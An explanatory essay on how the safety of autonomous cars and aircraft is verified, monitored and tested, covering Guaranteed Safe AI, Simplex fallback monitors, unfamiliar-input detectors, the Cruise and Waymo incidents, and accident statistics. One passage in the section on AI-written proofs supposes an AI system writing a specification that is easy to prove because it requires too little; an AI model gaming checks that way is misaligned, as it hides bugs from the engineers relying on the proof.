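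*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces one picture for each state, and applies it to systems including a simulated braking system. Using one picture per state simplifies the calculation but leaves out variation in lighting and weather. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) add inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. A proof then covers every combination of conditions within those ranges.

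They tested their verification method on emergency braking. With an existing generator of greyscale images, they settled every part of the set of starting states, either by proving it safe or by finding a failure. The best earlier method had left 38 per cent unsettled. With their own generator of colour images, they settled more than 80 per cent. Nobody had previously reported results for that version of the task.

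Akinwande and colleagues state that such a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the generator represents that system accurately. They trained their generator on simulated images, so a proof about a real car would also need evidence that the simulator resembles real roads. If the generator never produces an image of a person pushing a bicycle, for example, the proof could be valid and still not cover that situation.

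### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal would extend this approach to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of AI systems in safety-critical roles should have to provide a quantitative guarantee, because tests can miss serious failures. They would build the guarantee from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain
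- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a reliable limit on the probability of harm, relative to the world model

World models and verifiers can each be more or less rigorous. A world model could be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a causal model that experts have audited or, at the ambitious end, a simplification that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. A verifier could rely on anything from informal testing to a proof short enough for people to read.

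For a driverless car, the specification would be a ranked set of rules. The world model would cover the car's components, the weather, the road and people's behaviour. Monitors would check during each journey that the model's assumptions held, and a backup system with simpler rules would take over if they did not. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that correct object detection may have no formal definition, but point out that engineers can still define safety for the whole car, for example by requiring that it never touch a person. Their specification for a household robot, that no harm come to people, is much less precise, and they admit that harm is difficult to formalise.

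Critics object that nobody can build an adequate world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, quotes several of them. Andrew Dickson argues that any proof will apply only to a severely simplified picture of the world. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a proof would need a perfect account of what the model's makers do not know.

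Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That argument may hold for very advanced AI, but it hardly applies to a delivery robot, which can injure someone without understanding the world well.

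Their other reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a car takes ten steps a second and ε is one in a million. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least

0.999999³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96.5 per cent.

A wrong model doesn't necessarily cause a crash. But to meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours by lowering ε alone, engineers would have to get ε down to about three in 100 trillion. The proof can't establish a number that small, so they would need real-world evidence for it.

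Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them, without predicting which will occur. RSS already does this when it allows for the car ahead braking at any rate up to 8 m/s². The essay calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. The set is difficult to choose. If pedestrians in the model can step out at any moment and at any speed, a car can be proved safe only if it barely moves. Safety is easy to prove if the model assumes that pedestrians always wait at the kerb, but real pedestrians don't always wait.

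One commenter on the essay asked how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology. Another called the claim that useful ones are feasible "risible", and added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The point about monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which the monitor checks. The question about people is harder to answer. According to the essay itself, the approach is best suited to areas with a solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. City driving and care work largely depend on this, so for these machines the proposal is more promising for parts of the system, such as the brakes and the following distance, than for the whole.

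### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about software used to require so much expert labour that engineers reserved them for small, critical programs. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading AI models of late 2025 "crossed a threshold" in formal proof. Nobody has to trust the model, because a separate, non-AI program checks each proof and rejects any that are incorrect. Thousands of bad attempts therefore do no harm, as long as one succeeds.

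This could make proof routine for the conventional code in an autonomous machine, such as the code that applies the following-distance rule or triggers the brakes. Engineers could also repeat the proof after every software update, which used to be expensive. AI has helped with network verification too. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck, the program that came second in the 2026 competition, in about two months under two researchers' direction. But large networks can still take too long to bound.

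The specification matters more when proofs are easier to produce. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that if a specification is subtly wrong or incomplete, the bug remains despite the proof. Uber could have proved that its software braked for every pedestrian it predicted would enter the car's lane. That proof would not have protected the woman in Tempe, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

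AI can also write specifications. *Specula* (2026) describes a fully automatic system that writes them for complex software and uses them to look for errors. This reduces the work of writing a specification, but someone still has to establish that it expresses what people wanted. *AuXSpec* (2026) treats this as a central question for programming problems, where researchers can compare a specification with known examples of correct results. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that ordinary verification offers little help here, since it checks only whether the program meets the specification. If one AI system writes both the specification and the proof, it may also write a specification that is easy to prove because it requires too little.

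The comparison is harder for a machine among people than for a sorting program, because the written specification does not fully capture what designers intend. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. In the following-distance example, a gap of 58 metres is safe if the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but too short if it may brake at 10 m/s². An AI system could find many such disagreements and prove what follows from each choice. Engineers would still have to measure how hard real cars brake, and regulators would have to decide how rare harder braking must be for the rule to ignore it.

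## What should a machine do when it meets a situation it cannot handle?

If the car ahead brakes harder than the following-distance rule allows for, the designers' proof no longer covers the car behind, which must still act. Designers prepare for this with a run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the main system during operation and can override it. The machine then switches to a simpler controller, stops, or hands over to a person.

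### A simple controller behind a complex one

Most run-time protection follows the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents in engineering work, credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions. A much simpler fallback controller can do only a few things, such as brake in a straight line, but engineers have verified that it does them safely. A monitor keeps checking whether the fallback could still bring the machine to safety, and a switch gives the fallback control just before it would be too late.

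The difficulty is in the timing. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stationary lorry, and its fallback controller brakes at 4 m/s². To stop, the car needs

20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres.

If the monitor and the brakes together take 0.4 seconds to act, the car travels another 8 metres before braking, so the switching limit has to be at least 58 metres from the lorry. If the designers set it at 50 metres, braking would begin 42 metres from the lorry and the car would hit it at 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. A limit of 100 metres would leave plenty of room, but the fallback would keep interrupting normal driving. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule afresh for each use.

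This arrangement lets engineers focus their assurance work on the small part of the system. To claim that the car will not hit a stationary lorry that its monitor has detected, they need evidence about the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the brakes. The claim doesn't depend on the millions of weights in the complex controller, so developers can retrain it without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting what a learned controller may do, since engineers often cannot verify the controller itself. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 sets out the same approach for aircraft with functions too complex to assure by the usual methods.

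Some engineers do without a verified fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that check escape plans during operation and can always return to the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that such checks are enough to keep a machine safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In their simulations, groups of F-16 fighters controlled by neural networks never collided, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

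Real F-16s have carried a system like this since 2014, with the pilot taking the place of the complex controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to avoid the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. This works because the ground does not move and climbing is nearly always safe. A car in city traffic has no such manoeuvre, and a stored map cannot show where the pedestrians are.

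### When the monitor and the controller share a sensor

The lorry example assumes that the monitor has the lorry's position. If the monitor gets its distances from the same camera and network as the complex controller, and the network misses the lorry, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear and never switch.

A second copy of the network would miss the lorry too. According to *GURU*, nuclear engineers regard software faults shared by identical copies as the main reason digital safety systems fail together, and their established defence is to build the copies differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the same reasoning to learned components and favours using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The emergency braking that Uber switched off in its Tempe car was this kind of protection.

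When a machine has different kinds of sensors, its designers have to decide what it does when the sensors disagree. A car that brakes whenever either the radar or the camera reports an object will brake for the false alarms of both. A car that brakes only when both report an object, as SMIRK does, will have fewer false alarms but will miss objects that only one sensor detects.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

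A monitor can also check for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs that do not resemble the network's training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a common sign because of how its developers set up the training. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs may well accept the common sign, because the training data contains many examples of it.

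Whole streams of input can change as well. A network trained on daytime images may have to work at night, or a camera's mounting may loosen and start to vibrate. In one of Hodge and colleagues' examples, a software module calculates a temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the correct answers do not. For example, a pedestrian at night should still be classified as a pedestrian, even though the image is darker than anything in the training data.

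Detectors of unfamiliar inputs mostly belong to four families.

| What the detector measures | When it raises an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The network's highest score is low | Networks often give high scores to unfamiliar inputs |
| Distance | The network's internal description of the input is far from those of the training examples | The description may leave out whatever is unusual |
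| Reconstruction | A second network, trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, rebuilds this one badly | It may rebuild simple unfamiliar images well |
| Disagreement | Several separately trained networks give different answers | They may all make the same mistake |

Engineers usually test a detector on unfamiliar inputs they have chosen themselves. A detector that rejects photographs of cats and furniture may still accept an overturned lorry, so good results on such photographs are weak evidence that it will reject one.

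Because unfamiliar situations are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of familiar ones. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million frames will produce about 95 correct alarms and 50,000 false ones.

| Frames | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
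| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

95 ÷ 50,090 ≈ 0.2 per cent.

At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm every two seconds on average. Half the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell from one in 20 familiar frames to about one in 10,500. Requiring alarms in several consecutive frames would help only partly, because false alarms, like SMIRK's misses, tend to occur in consecutive frames.

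The same detector is much more useful for lasting changes, such as fog or a dirty lens. If fog makes half of all frames unfamiliar, 95 per cent of the detector's alarms are correct. But it can still be nearly useless for picking out one strange object on a clear day. A car that stopped at every alarm would hardly move, so designers have to choose a milder response, such as slowing down a little or asking a person for advice.

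### Stopping as the fallback

When a driverless car cannot continue, it usually seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked off the road. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the car industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimises it.

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company mostly owned by General Motors, graded its cars' responses to malfunctions in five steps. The grades appear in the engineering firm Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

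| Grade | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the backup system and steer clear of places such as junctions |
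| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

A more serious fault leaves a car with fewer places to stop. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops outside a fire station may delay a fire engine. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a walking robot may fall on someone if its power goes off.

### The Cruise accident

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After their light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. Koopman and Exponent give these times, in seconds from when the Cruise car hit her.

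| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | The car's software predicts that she will cross its lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane and soon stops in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
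| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again with the woman underneath |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by starting to brake the instant she landed in its lane. Koopman replies that the danger was apparent earlier. The car was tracking both the woman, who was standing in the next lane, and a Nissan heading for her, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. The car had also accelerated towards her earlier, while she was in its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

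The car's second movement was meant as a safety measure. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact had been. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the laser scanners that the collision software relied on, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore treated the collision as a side impact, which required the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it set off to find a better place to stop. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time.

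A check for a different problem ended the dragging. The woman's body held the car back and a front wheel spun. After a few seconds, the software registered the mismatch between the wheels' speeds as a malfunction and stopped the car, which could otherwise have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident, so this was another functional insufficiency.

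Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, after it had begun pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet. If the car had waited for their approval, they could have kept it still. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. Cruise's designers had treated pulling over as the cautious choice, but once the software has lost track of a person, moving needs at least as much justification as staying still.

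Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the recall of the collision software in all 950 of the company's driverless systems and states that the updated version would have kept the car stationary. As with Uber's changes after Tempe, this is weak evidence of how the updated system would behave in other collisions.

The woman survived her severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). Nobody at Cruise seems to have called the emergency services, but a bystander did. The next day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but Cruise's representatives did not mention it when they met state and federal regulators. They relied on a video to show it, and poor internet connections spoiled the video in three of the meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

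Koopman suspects public anger about stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise's engineers to get cars out of the way quickly. In the summer before the accident, a line of stopped Cruise cars blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach district.

### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, Waymo's cars in the same city stood still when they should have moved. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), quoted by Stanford CIS, presents the outage as a test of the company's service and reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go,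 and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late and the cars waited in the road.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled Waymo robotaxis, though some may have been counted more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

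Waymo's staffing shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. Suppose, since the company does not publish the real figures, that an agent needs 30 seconds for each request and a car normally asks once an hour. The agents can then answer 140 requests a minute and receive only 50. Now suppose that 500 of the cars meet a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and ask for confirmation each time. The other 2,500 still need about 42 answers a minute, which leaves 98 for the 500:

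500 ÷ 98 ≈ 5.1 minutes between answers for each car.

Each of those cars would drive for two minutes and then wait at a junction for about three. The agents had ample time to handle requests that arrived independently, but a power cut causes hundreds of cars to send the same request at once. Each car's caution may have been reasonable by itself. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalling looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

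Waymo has since adjusted its software, given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. It has declined to say how long its cars blocked traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that when officials asked in January how many had stalled, Waymo cited trade secrets.

### Drivers who watch and take over

Koopman thinks a safety driver in the Cruise car would probably have prevented the dragging, and might have slowed down before the first impact. Anyone at the wheel would notice running over a person, but to slow down beforehand, the driver would have to keep watching closely after hours in which the car had needed no help, which Uber's operator in Tempe did not do.

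Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War. Norman Mackworth, working for the Royal Air Force, asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times each half hour. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the remaining three.

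Reliable automation adds to the problem. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes, they caught about 82 per cent. The difference disappeared when the volunteers' only task was to monitor the engines.

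Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. In a 2018 study, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The car then failed to react to a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its lane. The team had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of them, or 28 per cent, crashed while looking straight at the object, many because they had expected the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks gaze would not have identified these drivers as likely to crash.

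A car can instead ask the driver to take over. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported that 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading, long enough for a car at that speed to travel about 190 metres. People respond faster but less well in an emergency. When Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle instead of seven, they decided sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more.

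Most of these experiments used simulators or test tracks and people with little practice, so professional safety drivers may do better. The results are still evidence against any safety case that relies on a person to catch rare, sudden failures. They are much weaker evidence against asking for help when the person has at least ten seconds to respond, or when the car has already stopped safely.

### Remote assistance

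Remote assistants normally respond to a car's requests for help rather than watching it and waiting for it to fail. They might, for example, suggest a path round a closed road while the car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes. This avoids much of the vigilance problem and still provides human judgement, but the software has to detect when the car needs help. The Cruise car moved off without sending a request.

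In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. All of them refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's published figures at least allow a rough estimate of workload. Its cars drive more than four million miles a week, so each of the 70 agents on duty covers about

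4,000,000 ÷ (168 hours × 70) ≈ 340 miles of driving an hour.

Some companies employ remote assistants to help when a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, puts its assistants on 12-hour shifts with breaks (Aurora, 2026). Tesla's assistants typically do 7.5 hours of active work, and they can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. In its letter to Markey, Waymo adds that staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent replies.

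The companies were more open about transmission delays.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | Not given |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 milliseconds | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not given |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back | Not given |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

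Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk and cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That finding applies to remote steering, which most of these companies do not allow. For remote assistance, the time a person takes to understand the scene and reply matters more. Waymo describes its average total time as "a matter of seconds", and in five seconds a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres. The car therefore has to be safe while it waits, whether the signal takes 150 milliseconds or 250. An average also doesn't show how long replies take on days like the power cut. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued after the outage that regulators should set rules for remote operations.

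Remote staff can also give wrong answers. The companies told Markey that their software rejects unsafe advice, and Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But the NTSB found that another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The software can check advice against what it detects reliably, such as a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to catch a mistake about the thing it needed help with.

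## How much testing would show that a machine is safe?

A company could put a car on the road with its monitors, fallback controllers and remote staff, and count the accidents. The count would include accidents from causes nobody foresaw, which is the main advantage of this kind of evidence. But serious accidents are rare even among human drivers, so a safe car and an unsafe one can have identical records for a very long time.

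### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a car kills people at a rate of r deaths per mile. If every mile carries the same risk and the miles are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about

e⁻ʳⁿ,

where e is roughly 2.718. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r needs enough miles for this chance to fall to 5 per cent. For any level of confidence C, the requirement is

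n ≥ −ln(1 − C) ÷ r,

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 per cent, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The tester therefore needs about three times the distance in which a car with rate r would cause one death on average.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013:

3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

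A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far, and the result would hold only if nobody were killed. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a car no safer than human drivers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of killing someone over that distance. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the tested car is safe.

The same formula gives very different answers for different targets.

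| Rate to rule out | Testing without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 miles | 3,000 miles |
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Testing alone can show that a machine meets the modest targets. The last row is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. The 3 billion hours of testing it requires would take one machine about 340,000 years.

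Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly prove that if a car has a small probability p of an accident in each hour, it has at least a 13.5 per cent chance of driving 1/p hours without one (the exact figure is close to 37 per cent), so a test of that length can't reliably tell it from a car that never has accidents. They put the human rate at one fatal accident in a million hours, or 30 million miles, and want machines to be 1,000 times safer, which would take more than 30 billion miles to show. Their 30 million miles is far below RAND's 275 million because they assume a death rate about three times as high and stop at 1/p instead of 3/p.

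### Showing that a car is better than people

Testing requires the fewest miles if the car kills no one. Over enough miles, though, even a very good car will kill someone, and the tester then has to compare its death count with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show it.

Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. But a count that averages 43 typically varies by about √43, or 6.6, through luck alone. For 95 per cent confidence, the gap has to be at least 1.645 times as large as this variation:

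1.645 × 6.6 ≈ 10.8 deaths.

The gap between the two counts reaches that size at 5 billion miles and is too small at shorter distances. Even at 5 billion miles, the car would pass only half the time, because its count is as likely to come out above its average as below. An 80 per cent chance of passing takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion for a car that is only 5 per cent safer.

The safety record of human drivers also changes during the test. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles, so an autonomous car that beat the old figure might not beat the new one.

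Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need about 225 years to drive 5 billion miles. Waymo's fleet, which drives more than four million miles a week, could cover 275 million miles in about 16 months and 5 billion in 24 years. Large fleets have made some of these tests practical, but only after the cars were released and carrying passengers.

Testers need fewer miles if they count something more common than deaths. Showing a 20 per cent improvement in reported injuries takes 161 million miles, with the same 80 per cent chance of passing. A car that causes fewer injuries could still cause more deaths if its rare accidents were unusually violent. Companies have also counted disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that fewer disengagements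 do not necessarily mean a safer car, because safety drivers who trust the car may fail to take over.

### Software for aircraft

Computer scientists reached the same conclusion about aircraft software long before driverless taxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or 10 billion hours.

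| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

In practice, engineers fix bugs as they find them, and they can use a reliability growth model to predict the latest version's reliability from past improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough for an aircraft after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs would be so rare by then that the 23rd bug alone would take more than 300,000 years to appear.

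The one exception they found is a system that receives an input only once a day. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same target takes about 16 months. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed up its tests this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing before giving the program an even chance of running for another billion.

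They also explain why fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later fixes remove rarer ones and improve the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, much like Koopman's heavy tail of rare surprises. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except another long run without a failure.

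Littlewood and Strigini object to claims that a system has met the aviation target when nobody has the evidence, but they do not think the target itself is absurd. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a rate of one failure in a billion hours gives about a 10 per cent chance that one of them will suffer such a failure. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that their earlier message still held, but denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, what else engineers know about it and how much testing someone will pay for.

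### Testing two halves separately

Redundancy seems to offer a way out. Suppose a car has two separate subsystems for detecting obstacles, either of which can prevent a collision, and each fails about once in 32,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in

32,000 × 32,000 ≈ 1 billion hours,

yet testers can check each subsystem with about 96,000 hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on separate sensing subsystems for this kind of saving, and estimate that validating the sensing would take on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded data.

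The saving depends on the two subsystems failing independently, which Littlewood and Strigini doubt. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, using several versions together helped much less than it would have if their failures were independent. Teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for every version. Heavy rain might likewise make a camera and a laser scanner fail at the same time. If just one in 100 of the first subsystem's failures coincides with a failure of the second, both fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, some 300 times too often. To measure such coincidences directly, testers would have to run the pair together for the original billion hours.

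### What prior confidence can buy

Testers usually know something about a machine before they test it. They may know, for example, that a car has a simple, verified emergency brake to back up its neural networks. Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge. They first state how probable they think each possible accident rate is (the prior), then revise those probabilities using the test results.

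An engineer may have good grounds for one statement about a car's safety but not for a complete prior, a curve that gives a probability for every possible accident rate. Picking a convenient curve adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the answer when the test data contain few accidents or none. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer makes one main statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers", and sets a minimum accident rate that no car could beat. Of all the priors that fit these statements, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

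For a car with no deaths on its record, that prior reduces to two possibilities. There is a 90 per cent chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10 per cent chance that it is fractionally worse than they are, which makes the odds 9 to 1 in its favour. Over 69 million miles, the safer car would have about a 99 per cent chance of killing nobody, and the other about 47 per cent. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by

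0.99 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.1,

which brings them to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. The engineer has reached 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers with 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the starting point. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 per cent, and the other figures follow from their formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death |
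|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An engineer who starts out 95 per cent confident that a machine is safe needs no test miles, so the result is only as reliable as the reasons for that initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on the verification of simple safety subsystems, on simulation, and on the record of similar systems.

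A strong enough record of past successes would be hard to find. Under a rule used by Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all of n projects should put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which reaches 90 per cent after eight successes. But success here means a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and confirming that for a single car by testing alone would take more than 27 billion miles without a death. A 90 per cent prior would therefore have to rest mostly on the engineering, and even a verified emergency brake depends on its sensors.

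Conservative Bayesian inference can also require much more evidence than other methods. Suppose a car has caused 43 deaths and its maker claims a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers. Even with a 90 per cent prior, the method requires 79 billion miles of driving, against about 6 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation. It never supports a claim stronger than the original goal, however long a clean record lasts, because the engineer gave no grounds for believing anything better.

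### Do old miles still count after a change?

The calculations so far assume that neither the car nor its surroundings change, but companies keep updating their software and moving into new cities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest view, that a company must start counting miles again if it changes a single line of the planning software, because the new line may cause a failure that could not have occurred during the earlier miles.

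Zhao and colleagues look for a middle course. They suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and that its engineers are confident to some degree that a new version is no worse. To reach 95 per cent confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers, the company needs roughly the following number of further miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles |
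|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

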